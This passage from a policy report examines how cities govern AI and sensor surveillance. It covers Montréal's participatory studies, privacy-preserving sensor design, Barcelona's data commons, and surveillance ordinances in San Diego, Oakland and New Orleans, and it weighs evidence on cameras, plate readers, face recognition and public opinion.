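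The proposal draws on work with residents and community organisations in Montréal. In the first study, researchers interviewed 28 people about what makes a street welcoming or hostile and grouped their answers under accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve participants individually rated pictures of 20 streets, discussed them in small groups and then agreed on group ratings. Discussion brought people closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed. They agreed more about things they could see in a picture than about whether a street was inclusive.

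The team then trained a model on 120 rated images and applied it to about 45,000 pictures of the city. For each picture, it predicted how each of six social groups, and all the raters together, would score four criteria, giving 28 scores. On images held back from training, the model accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in ratings, a good fit to the judgements of 12 raters. But if nobody belonged to more than one group, each group had two members on average, so a citywide map of one group's views may reflect the views of only two people.

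In the second study, 30 community organisations helped create 37,710 comparisons between pairs of computer-generated images of public spaces over two years. Mushkani (2026) reports in a doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, that the team used these comparisons to tune an image generator towards the pictures people preferred. Residents then compared the tuned model's images with those of the original.

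| Judgement | Number | Share of all | Share of those with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the tuned model | 700 | 33% | 70% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14% | 30% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% | – |

A company selling the tuned model could truthfully advertise that it won 70 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Mushkani argues that a city should report the neutral answers too, because they may mean that the criterion depends on context or that a picture can't settle the question. They may also mean that the two images were equally bad or that the annotators were tired, and the number of neutral answers alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

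Mushkani proposes a public register of which values a city can measure and which remain in dispute, and a standing panel of residents to update it. The panel can recommend pausing or revising a system, but whether this gives residents power depends on what happens when officials disagree. Amsterdam's welfare claimants also had a council, which recommended stopping Smart Check, and the city continued for more than a year. Mushkani insists that participation should carry authority at fixed points in a project and proposes writing audit rights and expiry dates into contracts. The two systems were for planning, and their rules exclude enforcement, so the studies offer little evidence on how residents and police would share control of a camera network.

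### Collecting less in the first place

CityOS, the New York and New Jersey researchers' design for street sensors, reduces residents' need to control their data by collecting less of it. It has no connection with Barcelona's platform of the same name. Cavicchioli and colleagues start from the reason consent failed in the camera example, which is that people walking past a sensor haven't logged in to anything, may not carry a phone, and can't click "agree". The system therefore has to protect them, with stricter rules for data that could reveal more. Live applications keep no data, and their output stays nearby. The system adds random noise to statistics for one place, such as parking forecasts. For measurements across the city, such as the popularity of subway routes, phones send encrypted reports within a personal privacy budget.

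The noise and the budget rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. In its basic form, for any possible result,

P(result if your data is included) ≤ e^ε × P(result if it is not).

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, including your data makes any particular result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so nobody can learn much about you from seeing it. For a simple headcount, the system achieves this by adding random noise, typically about 1/ε, or ten people. That hardly matters when 600 pedestrians cross in an hour, but at three in the morning it hides whether anybody crossed.

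Ten results with a privacy loss of 0.1 each can add up to a total loss of 1 for one person, which allows some combinations of results to be 2.7 times as likely with that person's data as without it. A privacy budget caps the total. With a hypothetical weekly budget of 1, your phone would contribute to ten citywide measurements of that size and then stop. The phone enforces the limit, so a planner can't get an eleventh measurement from it that week by asking again.

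At a single junction, the phone gives its owner less control. The equipment there broadcasts how much privacy loss its statistics cause, and an app adds this to the running total. A pedestrian can watch the total rise, but the statistics still include everyone who walks past the camera. People without smartphones don't get a running total, and the citywide measurements omit them. A city that relied on those measurements to plan bus routes could overlook some of the residents who need buses most.

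The design can't stop operators from pooling data or governments from pursuing broad surveillance, so the designers leave those problems to law or policy. Law or policy may also have to forbid apps that harvest what the equipment broadcasts, and the designers expect regulation and consumer pressure to restrain companies whose software is on nearly every phone. Even so, police would have less to demand from such a system, because the city would not have kept a month of video to hand over.

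### Whether public ownership restrains the state

Barcelona's policy did not aim to collect less data. Cavicchioli and colleagues cite the city's sensor-equipped smart poles and Singapore's programme as examples of the worldwide spread of urban sensing. The city's 2018 data measure was meant to make information move more easily inside the administration. Bria and colleagues complained that departments kept data in separate "silos" and proposed a common store, the data lake. Their diagram of the city's "data commons" includes the municipal police, the Guàrdia Urbana, alongside the transport and housing agencies.

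That doesn't establish that police ever searched housing records. But silos, though inefficient, protect people because an officer who wants another department's file has to ask for it. Once the files are in one place, that protection depends on access rules. Bain, who supports the policy, writes that some uses of data for the common good "may prevail over individual rights", and lists limits on what the data can be used for and the city's role as guardian among the unresolved issues. Barcelona City Council's *Scope of application* leaves "security and protection systems" to other municipal rules. The quoted phrase could cover cameras or only computer security.

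Public ownership does make it easier to hold a city to account. As in Amsterdam, no vendor can claim the code as a trade secret or quietly switch on a sharing feature in software that the city runs itself. Barcelona also has to comply with European data protection law, and its protocol for algorithms requires proportionate use and human supervision. Residents had much less to rely on in Toronto, where a company proposed the data trust that would have overseen its own sensors.

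However, these safeguards come from publication and law, and a city could own everything and have neither. Rio's city hall already controlled its traffic cameras when it opened them to police investigations, which made the change easier because no company's contract stood in the way. A council that owns its cameras can turn them off without paying to end a vendor's contract, but it can also give the police access without asking a vendor or residents for permission.

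## San Diego, Oakland and New Orleans: councils that wrote rules for surveillance

Public ownership alone doesn't limit what a city lets its police do with the sensors it owns. Surveillance ordinances like Berkeley's are meant to set limits through a council vote, and the ACLU launched a national campaign for such laws in 2016. San Diego and Oakland passed one, while New Orleans wrote narrower rules for face recognition.

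### Streetlights that became police cameras

In 2016 San Diego's council approved a $30 million partnership with General Electric, proposed by the city's sustainability department, to refit thousands of streetlights. According to Marx's *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*, efficient lamps would save enough energy to pay for the project, and sensors would supply public data on weather, traffic and parking. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by the campaign group PANA, reports that the police took well over a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras.

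From 2018, police used the streetlight footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a fried-chicken restaurant. The cameras also filmed a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and the footage later helped to convict the deputy. During the Black Lives Matter protests in May and June 2020, police used the streetlight data at least 35 times in five days. Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance* notes that they were by then investigating misdemeanours such as vandalism as well as serious crimes.

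The council had approved a project about energy and traffic, so this was function creep, and most residents learned of it late. Khalid Alexander, a community organiser, heard about the cameras through a tip in July 2019, as Irani and Alexander (2021) recall in *The Oversight Bloc*. Organisers from heavily policed neighbourhoods joined technology workers, and more than 30 organisations eventually formed the TRUST SD coalition. In September 2020 the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, ordered the cameras off until the city had an ordinance. Public pressure was enough to stop the system even though San Diego had no surveillance law at that point.

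The ordinance took two years to write. San Diego Reader reports that the police requested last-minute changes, which sent it back for more work in 2022, and the council adopted it that August. DSA San Diego, a socialist group in the coalition, says the police officers' union also won a blanket exemption for technology that federal investigators bring to the city.

### The ACLU's model law, clause by clause

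The ACLU publishes a model that local campaigners adapt. The 2024 version, ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), applies to every city department and works as follows:

1. **Notice.** The department puts its impact report and use policy on the city's website at least 21 days before a public hearing.
2. **Impact report.** This explains how the technology works, what it is for, what it costs and how the department will choose locations. It must also identify possible harm to civil rights and the measures that will prevent it.
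3. **Use policy.** This lists permitted and forbidden uses, who may share the data, how long the department will keep it and why it needs to keep it that long.
4. **Vote.** The council may approve the technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it safeguards civil liberties, and it has no disparate impact (disproportionate harm) on any community.
5. **Annual report.** The department discloses uses, data sharing, complaints, audit results, costs and, where relevant, locations by census tract. The council must end or amend any use that no longer passes the test.
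6. **Right to sue.** Anyone may ask a court to stop a violation, and a plaintiff who wins recovers legal costs. The city must delete data that it collected unlawfully and can't use it as evidence against members of the public.

A department needs a council vote before it applies for a grant, borrows equipment, agrees to share data or puts an approved tool to a new purpose. The rule on borrowing would cover the free trials that vendors use to get plate readers past American councils. The rule on new purposes would have required San Diego's police to get a vote before they used the streetlight footage in 2018.

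The model also covers equipment that a city already has. Departments must start the approval process within 120 days of the law taking effect, and must stop using any tool that the council has not approved within 180 days of its submission. Delay therefore helps a tool's opponents, whereas it would normally help the department already using it.

The rules have weak points, though. The 21-day rule covers the impact report and the policy but not the vendor's contract, where Berkeley's oversight board found many of the terms that worried it. The disparate impact test is so strict that Chicago's gunshot sensors would have struggled to pass it if aldermen had applied it literally. The department that wants the technology also writes the report on its dangers. The San Diego Police Department wrote in its *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024) that the streetlight cameras record around the clock in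 public areas "where no reasonable expectation of privacy exists". The judge in the Tulsa County plate-reader case has since rejected that reasoning for searches of stored plate records.

### San Diego under its own rules

San Diego's ordinance gave departments a year to get approval for the surveillance tools they already had. Departments identified about 300, more than 70 of them used by the police, according to Times of San Diego. Meeting the deadline would have required nearly six approvals a week. KPBS (2023) reported that none had reached the council by July 2023, and that members voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026 and narrow the definition of surveillance technology. Otherwise, according to Cities Today, the city would probably have had to pause tools that staff used every day.

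Streetlight cameras, which had prompted the law, were the first technology to complete the process. In August 2023 the council allowed police to put cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights (Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023)), and the contract followed in November. The police press release announcing the approval, *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023), refers to "nearly 8 months of discussion".

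In January 2024 the council amended the ordinance again, by six votes to two. Axios (2024) reports that the majority considered the ordinance inefficient because it required reviews of uncontroversial items such as key-card access to city buildings. Activists agreed that some items could be exempt, but EFF said the amended law had lost some of its force and had many exemptions for the police. The ACLU's wording leaves room for this dispute because its list of surveillance technologies includes radio-frequency scanners, which many key-card systems use.

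The objection that these reviews are burdensome is fair. Reviewing a door lock takes staff time and protects hardly anyone, and eight months is a long wait for a tool that police believe will help catch murderers. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, responded to such concerns with a rival model law, the *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, which simplifies the ACLU's requirements so that more places will adopt it. The objection about delay is weaker for equipment already in use. San Diego's police kept using theirs while they waited, so residents bore most of the burden of the delay.

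The backlog reached the council in December 2025, when members considered 54 police technologies at one meeting. KPBS (2025) reports nearly six hours of public comment and discussion, or less than seven minutes for each technology. The council approved 52 unanimously, including SWAT robots and vehicle trackers. The streetlight cameras passed by six votes to two and the plate readers by five to three. According to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), the city's Privacy Advisory Board had recommended that police stop using the readers unless they adopted dozens of new rules, most of which the police agreed to accept or consider. EFF cites reports that police had shared plate data with federal agencies and used the cameras at Comic-Con and Pride without the required approval.

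Eleven months later the council reversed itself. It learned that the police internal affairs unit had used plate readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department told reporters that it had used the readers in six misconduct inquiries, and that its policy did not limit their use to criminal investigations (PANA). If so, the council had approved the policy without realizing that it allowed this.

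Three council members who had voted for the licence plate readers in 2025 withdrew their support, which created a majority against them large enough to override a veto. The council president brought the annual review forward, and on 16 November the council voted seven to nil against the readers. It also rejected the streetlight cameras by five to two, because the contract of nearly $12 million did not allow the city to keep one without the other (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*).

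By noon the next day, the only officers who still had access were two administrators closing the system down. Denver's mayor had extended a plate-reader contract that the council unanimously opposed. San Diego's ordinance let its council withdraw permission to use the cameras, which is a stronger power than a vote on a contract.

### Oakland: a commission that advises

Oakland's rules grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub planned at the city's port. According to Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, residents' campaign against the hub led the city to create a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. The city passed an ordinance in 2018. ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* welcomed the ordinance and said it required "review and approval" by the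 commission and the council. But the ordinance text that Pandey and Saxena quote only requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation before it votes, so the commission can't block anything by itself.

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission influences policy through advice. The council banned city departments from using face recognition in 2019, with the commission's support. Much of the commission's recent work has been more routine. Its *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026) records that in April members backed a police tool that shows details of communications but not their content, and that the police agreed to add a statement on policy violations to their report. In June the commission accepted, without discussion, a report on police requests for footage from cameras that the public works department uses against illegal dumping (*July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda*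 (2026)). Police use of cameras installed for another purpose also caused uproar in San Diego, but in Oakland a written policy governs it and the police have to account for it in public.

In October 2025 the commission voted four to two against a new contract with Flock for license plate readers because of the risks of data sharing (Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025)). A month later more than 100 people, most of them opponents of the contract, signed up to speak to a council committee, which split two to two (Oakland North, 2025). The full council then approved a two-year, $2 million contract seven to one (Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025)).

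The commission lost, but the council attached conditions that address its concerns. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, a brief summary, lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, two separate approvals for any new sharing, quarterly independent audits and a new call for bids within 18 months. It also mentions resignations from the commission. By July 2026, according to a resident's comment in the City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology*, police wanted to expand the list of reasons officers could search the system. According to the same comment, 290 cameras made 638 million plate scans in 2025, or about 6,000 per camera per day.

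The commission has nine volunteer seats and no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. Secure Justice, the Oakland group that counts Flock cancellations, sued the city, alleging that the police and the city attorney's office broke the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. In Oakland the overseers seem to be the ones short of resources, though police departments elsewhere complain that oversight takes too much of their time.

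### New Orleans: alerts from a private network

New Orleans police have used face recognition since at least 2018, according to *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* (Mills, 2025). The council banned it in December 2020 but, at the mayor's request, replaced the ban in 2022 with an ordinance that allowed limited use.

Meanwhile a nonprofit called Project NOLA had built its own camera network, which Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, runs from an office at the University of New Orleans. According to Bolts, Project NOLA buys and places the cameras, monitors the footage and maintains the database of suspects. It operates more than 5,000 cameras, and *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) puts the number with face recognition at over 200. When one of these matched a face, Project NOLA sent police a live alert. Unlike London's police, who choose their own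 watchlist, police in New Orleans received alerts based on a list kept by a private organisation.

In April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts after concluding that they probably broke the 2022 ordinance. The Washington Post revealed the arrangement the following month. Lagarde says he was open about it from the start. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance permitted some face recognition but not live recognition by a third party.

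Kirkpatrick then asked the council to legalise the alerts. She cited the attack on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025 and the escape on 16 May of ten men from the city jail, one of whom Project NOLA's software then tracked (Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*). She also favoured a system run by the city, with limits on its use (ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*). A proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal programme of live face recognition. Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, and his mayoral campaign told Axios that the ordinance's effects and a new state law on immigration enforcement needed more study.

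The relationship seems to have continued after the suspension. According to the ACLU, emails that the researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests indicate that in November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people they wanted to find. The ordinance bound the police, but the cameras belonged to someone else and the arrangement was informal, so there was no purchase to vote on. The ACLU's model would cover this better because it requires approval for any agreement to use a private party's surveillance data. It would still depend on someone finding out about the agreement, as a newspaper and a researcher did in New Orleans.

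The council has since become more active. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026)). In September New Orleans turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing (Ludwig, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (2026)).

### How often councils refuse

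Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* that at least 20 American jurisdictions had passed laws based on the ACLU's campaign by 2021. They say the laws slowed police purchases and brought community leaders into decisions that had usually been made out of public view. Pandey and Saxena put the number at 25, counting any version of the law.

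San Diego has the clearest count of decisions. It approved all 54 police technologies in December 2025, and in November 2026 it refused two and renewed dozens. A low refusal rate could mean that councillors defer to the police, that most of the tools are unobjectionable, or that police don't propose tools they expect the council to refuse. The count also leaves out anything the council exempted in 2024, and it doesn't distinguish tools that passed only after police accepted new limits from tools that nobody questioned.

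Pandey and Saxena studied what happens to residents' objections by analysing the wording of 22 documents about surveillance oversight in Oakland, face recognition in Detroit and the child-neglect model in Allegheny County. They argue that officials record the comments that fit their forms, such as worries about data security, and lose the ones that reject a system altogether. They call this the "legibility trap". A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote, but police can bypass the vote in "exigent circumstances" that they define themselves.

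In their view, Oakland partly escaped the trap because the law allowed a refusal before any particular consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify each tool, and reviews were annual. San Diego's reversal is good evidence that annual reviews help. But a study of how officials write about participation can't show whether police watch people less, and the 2025 Flock vote suggests that the power to refuse in Oakland belongs to the council rather than to residents.

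### Whether oversight legitimises surveillance

The ACLU's Missouri branch acknowledges in *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* that a surveillance oversight law doesn't prevent a city from using surveillance technology, and only creates an open process for approving or denying it. Some police abolitionists object to these laws for that reason. CounterPunch's *Police Bureaucracy and Abolition* (2020) calls the approach "pacification", arguing that it draws opponents into hearings where the police set the agenda and then lets the police claim that the public approved.

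San Diego partly supports this. Its cameras were switched off in 2020, when the city had no surveillance ordinance. They were switched back on under one, with plate readers added, and the police publicised them as the first technology authorised under the new law.

Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, also wants abolition, but he argues in *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023) that campaigners should still use these laws despite their significant shortcomings, while amending them to give affected communities more power. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a similar case about policing in general in *Want to Abolish the Police?*, arguing that a police state won't dismantle itself and that people need control over it first.

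The main question is whether opponents would have won more without the process. In San Diego, the same coalition won in 2020 without an ordinance and in 2026 with one. Most places that cancelled plate-reader contracts in 2025 and 2026 probably had no ordinance either, since the Institute for Justice's list of them is more than ten times as long as the list of jurisdictions with an ordinance in 2021. Public anger therefore seems to matter more than the procedure. But San Diego's ordinance gave opponents a scheduled vote to focus on, because it required the council to vote on the cameras every year, and a majority that had backed them in 2025 had to defend them again.

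Southerland's strategy is less likely to work for technologies that don't make people angry. San Diego's council renewed the police department's authority to use dozens of other surveillance technologies on the same night it rejected the cameras.

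## What the cases have in common and where they differ

San Diego's council could switch off its cameras with one vote. Few of the other places had a public body with that power and the will to use it.

| Case | Who held the data | Who could end the system | Evidence of benefit | Who bore the errors | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | City Hall | The mayor | Plausible for storms, untested for crime | Unknown | The city's decision to help the police |
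| Toronto | Nobody, as nobody built it | Either party to the contract | None | Nobody | Opposition shrank the site, then the company left |
| American plate readers | Flock stores records that police own | Councils, by withholding money | About 11 per cent less vehicle theft in one study | Drivers stopped after wrong alerts | Immigration searches, stalking cases, cancellations |
| Hangzhou and Xinjiang | City and police, with suppliers | The government | Alibaba's own traffic figures | Drivers in one, Turkic Muslims in the other | Officials' own plans |
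| London | The Met | The Met, courts or Parliament | 962 arrests in a year | Few people, most of them Black | A rewritten policy, with a law promised |
| Hyderabad | State police, with access to private cameras | The state or its High Court | Few published figures | Unknown | Nothing yet |
| Chicago | Vendor and police | The mayor | Faster arrival, no fall in shootings | Residents of 12 police districts | An election promise |
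| Rotterdam and Amsterdam | The cities | City officials | Modest in Rotterdam, none in Amsterdam's pilot | Claimants, unevenly | An audit and a failed pilot |
| Barcelona | The city, often with contractors | The council | Data shared between departments | No record of any | Elections, staff resistance, old contracts |
| San Diego, Oakland, New Orleans | Police, vendors and a nonprofit | Councils, for what police use | Individual cases solved | Little data | Annual votes, press exposure |

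Researchers and reporters studied these places because people were arguing about them. Most systems get much less attention, so the cases can't show how often city sensing goes wrong. Birch and Rodas (2026), in *AI surveillance is already here. Urban governance isn't*, cite a study in which four out of five cities used AI surveillance tools or planned to, and fewer than a third had ethics oversight.

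Evidence of benefit rarely decided whether a system was kept. American towns cancelled plate readers in record numbers in August 2026, the month Flock publicised the best study supporting the cameras. Chicagoans voted for gunshot sensors after several studies had found no effect on shootings. Amsterdam is the clearest exception, because it stopped its welfare model after measuring how badly it worked.

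### The five claims

Flock is the best example of corporate control. Its default settings opened Mountain View's cameras to hundreds of agencies, and a town that leaves loses access to everyone else's cameras. Toronto's contract is also an example, since it limited what a public agency could recommend to councillors. But Alphabet, which is much larger than Flock, left Toronto with nothing built. A company gained more power from running a database that customers already depended on than from its wealth. In Hangzhou, London and Rio, officials set the aims, and Amsterdam's model had no vendor. Ziosi and colleagues describe power moving from mayors and councils to control rooms and the people who process the data. That may be true of daily decisions, but Rio's city hall redirected its cameras towards crime and Chicago's mayor switched off the microphones.

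The claim about state reach has the most support. Xinjiang's police could detain people over an app or a borrowed car. In democracies, police gained access to traffic cameras in Rio and streetlight cameras in San Diego, and American officers ran license plate searches for immigration agencies that some cities had refused to help. According to Statewatch, in May 2026 the Met used live face recognition at a protest for the first time.

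The reach of surveillance can also shrink. Biometric Update reports that Detroit's police made only nine face-recognition searches in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023. The drop followed a legal settlement that tightened their rules. In both Detroit and San Diego, though, someone outside the police had to force the change.

Unequal burden is well established in Xinjiang, in Chicago's coverage map and in Rotterdam's scores. It is unproven in Rio and Hyderabad, where nobody has published a comparison of camera density between rich and poor districts. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, contrary to the usual expectation. Plate readers record every driver who passes, and the clearest pattern of misuse is men tracking women.

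American studies differ on whether police face recognition widens racial gaps in arrests. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found wider gaps where police used it, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found no added disparity in arrests for violent offences. Both could be right if police treat violent suspects much the same everywhere but use the software more selectively for lesser crimes. The single-year comparison is weaker evidence of cause, because cities that already had wide gaps may have been more likely to buy the software.

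The claim that officials treat politics as engineering describes Rio in 2014 and Hangzhou very well, but it is less true of police cameras today. Rio's mayor presented the new cameras as a way to fight crime, Chicago's mayor campaigned against the microphones, and Amsterdam's officials argued openly about which kind of unfairness to reduce. Officials still treat politics as engineering in routine city management. In *The status quo*, a study of Quebec published in March 2026, Jieutsa finds that no explicit ideology sustains this habit. Cities keep turning to technical answers because they expect benefits from AI, belong to networks that promote it and have already built it into their work.

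Residents had no effective say in Xinjiang, and Hyderabad's cameras spread without a vote on face recognition. Elsewhere, residents had an effective say more often than the early critics would have expected. Torontonians got the project there cut from 190 acres to 12, and voters and campaigners ended hundreds of plate-reader contracts. But when Amsterdam's claimants asked the city to stop, it carried on for more than a year.

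Chicago raises a different problem for the critics, who often expect gains in power, privacy or participation to bring gains in the other two. *Surveilled urban futures* (2026), an article in *Urban Studies*, considers all three together in smart cities. Chicagoans took part, and 72 per cent of them asked for the sensors back.

### What accuracy would and wouldn't fix

Better models would have protected many of the people in these cases. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* mentions a driver whom police held at gunpoint because a reader had misread her plate. Accurate software would also have protected Shaun Thompson, who was questioned near London Bridge, the 161 vehicle owners whom Los Angeles police investigated in two months, and Chicagoans stopped because of a firework. In Rotterdam, representative training data would have removed some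 of the distortion, but far from all of it.

The stalking cases are different because the software worked. A more accurate plate reader makes it easier for an officer to track a former partner. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, writing in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cite a Washington Post count of at least 50 officers whom prosecutors or others had accused of such misuse. In one Missouri city, officers explained 85 per cent of their searches with a single word, and fewer than 3 per cent of searches mentioned a criminal case.

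Software can help here too. Flock sells a tool that flags suspicious search patterns, and one Georgia department fired five officers after using it. But the flags help only if the person reviewing them is honest. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective, assigned to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate readers, with running 20 improper searches himself. Mourtgos and Adams want compulsory outside audits, like those the FBI runs on police who use its databases. Such audits would change who controls the system, so they answer the structural complaint more directly than a better camera would.

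Control, reach and exposure would therefore remain, most plainly in Xinjiang, where most of the harm did not depend on errors. Exposure can change how people behave even when the system makes no errors. In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a survey of 1,435 American adults, 11.6 per cent said that in the previous year worry about the cameras had affected which routes they took or whether they made a trip. People may overstate this in a survey, but false alerts can't account for it.

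More accurate software could weaken an existing check on its use: lawsuits by people whom police have misidentified. Detroit's settlement followed such lawsuits. As errors become rarer, fewer people will have grounds to sue, and police will have more reason to use the software.

### The defenders' best evidence

Defenders can draw on extensive research on ordinary surveillance cameras, or CCTV. In 2019 Eric Piza, whose team also evaluated Chicago's gunshot sensors, worked with colleagues to combine 76 evaluations, 34 British and 24 American. Each compared the change in crime after cameras were installed with the change in a similar area without them. *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a guide from the College of Policing, a British police body, gives the main results.

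| Setting or type of crime | Evaluations | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant change |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant change |
| Cameras with several other measures, such as lighting | 14 | 34% lower |
| Cameras alone | 36 | No significant change |

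The overall figure comes from a relative effect size of 1.14, where 1 would mean that cameras made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.07 to 1.22, corresponds to a fall in crime of roughly 7 to 18 per cent. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White converted the same effect by another method in *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (2023) and got a fall of 10.1 per cent. They rated the review's quality as low, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each study, whereas the College of Policing thought it systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias. Results also varied greatly between places, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one city.

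Cameras rarely displaced crime to nearby areas. Of the 50 evaluations that checked for displacement, six found any. This is good evidence against the view that surveillance merely moves crime elsewhere.

The results by setting give less support to the systems in these cases. Cameras worked best in car parks, which have few entrances and one main kind of crime, and showed no clear effect in city centres, where London's police deploy many of theirs. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, a research review, mentions a study in which Chicago's cameras cut crime significantly in high-crime areas and had little effect elsewhere. This finding supports placing cameras where crime is worst, which also puts more of them in poor neighbourhoods.

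Live monitoring also mattered. Crime fell by 15 per cent where staff watched the screens, while cameras that only recorded had no significant effect. The benefit may have come from people who could respond. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms where staff saw crimes happening but could only call the emergency number, as any member of the public could. Defenders of AI could reasonably argue that software makes constant watching affordable for the first time, but these evaluations predate today's video models.

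Mourtgos and Adams produced the first rigorous estimate of how fixed plate readers affect crime. They used the dates on which 216 police agencies switched on their first camera and compared monthly crime there with crime at about 1,800 other agencies. Vehicle theft fell by about 11 per cent in the following year, and other property crime did not fall to a similar degree, which suggests the cameras were responsible. Two older randomised trials of plate readers on patrol cars found no fall in theft.

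Arrests for vehicle theft rose by about 16 per cent, but the rise began a few months before departments installed the cameras. The criminologists explain that departments often buy cameras during a wider push against car theft, and such a push could also account for some of the fall in thefts. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the company supplied the installation dates but neither paid for the research nor shaped its results, and the effect was concentrated in places with the most car theft.

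The gain in arrests is small in absolute terms. American police solved 8.2 per cent of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16 per cent increase would raise that to about 9.5 per cent. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute defends the cameras on the ground that the certainty of being caught deters criminals. The Cato Institute accepts this as sound criminology but rejects his conclusion. About nine in ten thefts would still not lead to an arrest, though thieves may fear the cameras more than the arrest rate warrants.

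Defenders make their most ambitious claims for face recognition. The study of 268 American cities found less felony violence and fewer homicides after police adopted it, with larger falls in cities that adopted it earlier. The larger falls are a little surprising, because early software was far less accurate than today's. The first departments to buy it may have been better run in other ways too. London's police have more direct evidence, in the form of arrests. According to Biometric Update, they scanned more than a million faces in Westminster in 2025 and made 147 arrests, or roughly one for every 7,000 faces.

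Gunshot sensors fare worst of the ten cases. *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* (2025) compared shootings in Chicago and found that sensors and cameras, alone or together, did not make police more likely to solve them.

### What people support

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, drawn at random from a large panel. About 64 per cent supported police use of face recognition and 11 per cent opposed it. Most supporters said they "tend to" support it, and only a quarter of those surveyed had heard much about how police use it.

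Black respondents were significantly more likely than others to oppose it, and white respondents to support it. Trust in the police made a larger difference. Support was 81 per cent among people who trust the police completely and 30 per cent among those who don't trust them at all. Only 39 per cent of that group were opposed.

The Home Office's comparison of support covers age, sex, ethnicity, sexuality and education, but not income. People with degrees were more likely to oppose the technology. Education is only a rough stand-in for income, but this result gives no sign that poorer people object most, which critics who speak on their behalf might expect. Graduates had also heard more about the technology, so the result may also mean that people who know more about it like it less.

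More Americans now oppose plate readers than support them. A YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46 per cent opposed to Flock's cameras and 38 per cent in favour (reported in Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*). A year earlier, a majority had been in favour. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 54.4 per cent were opposed and 34.6 per cent in favour. Opinion varied more by age than by race or sex, with opposition at 67.6 per cent among people aged 25 to 34 and 40.6 per cent among those over 64.

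Yet Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* reports that nearly 60 per cent of respondents in the same survey would keep existing programmes. Support varied with purpose, which helps reconcile these answers: 88.3 per cent accepted the cameras for finding missing children, but only 17.7 per cent did for monitoring protests. More than half said their support would rise if police adopted the safeguards they had chosen, the most popular of which was an independent outside audit. Many people seem to want the cameras for a few purposes and doubt that police will stop there, which is the critics' worry about function creep.

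### Why the outcomes differed

Zhang, Cox and Wang (2026) argue in *AI urbanism, AI urbanismS* that cities are pursuing different projects rather than versions of one model. They examined how people justify urban AI in Shenzhen, Boston and Barcelona, following Michel Foucault's question of how a claim comes to count as true. They call Shenzhen's project "predictive orchestration". Boston's is "modest counter-conduct", after Foucault's term for resisting a way of being governed. Barcelona's is "procedurally bounded conditionality", meaning roughly that the city accepts AI within limits set by its procedures. According to the University of Sheffield's summary, the three differ in how they organise authority, accountability and participation.

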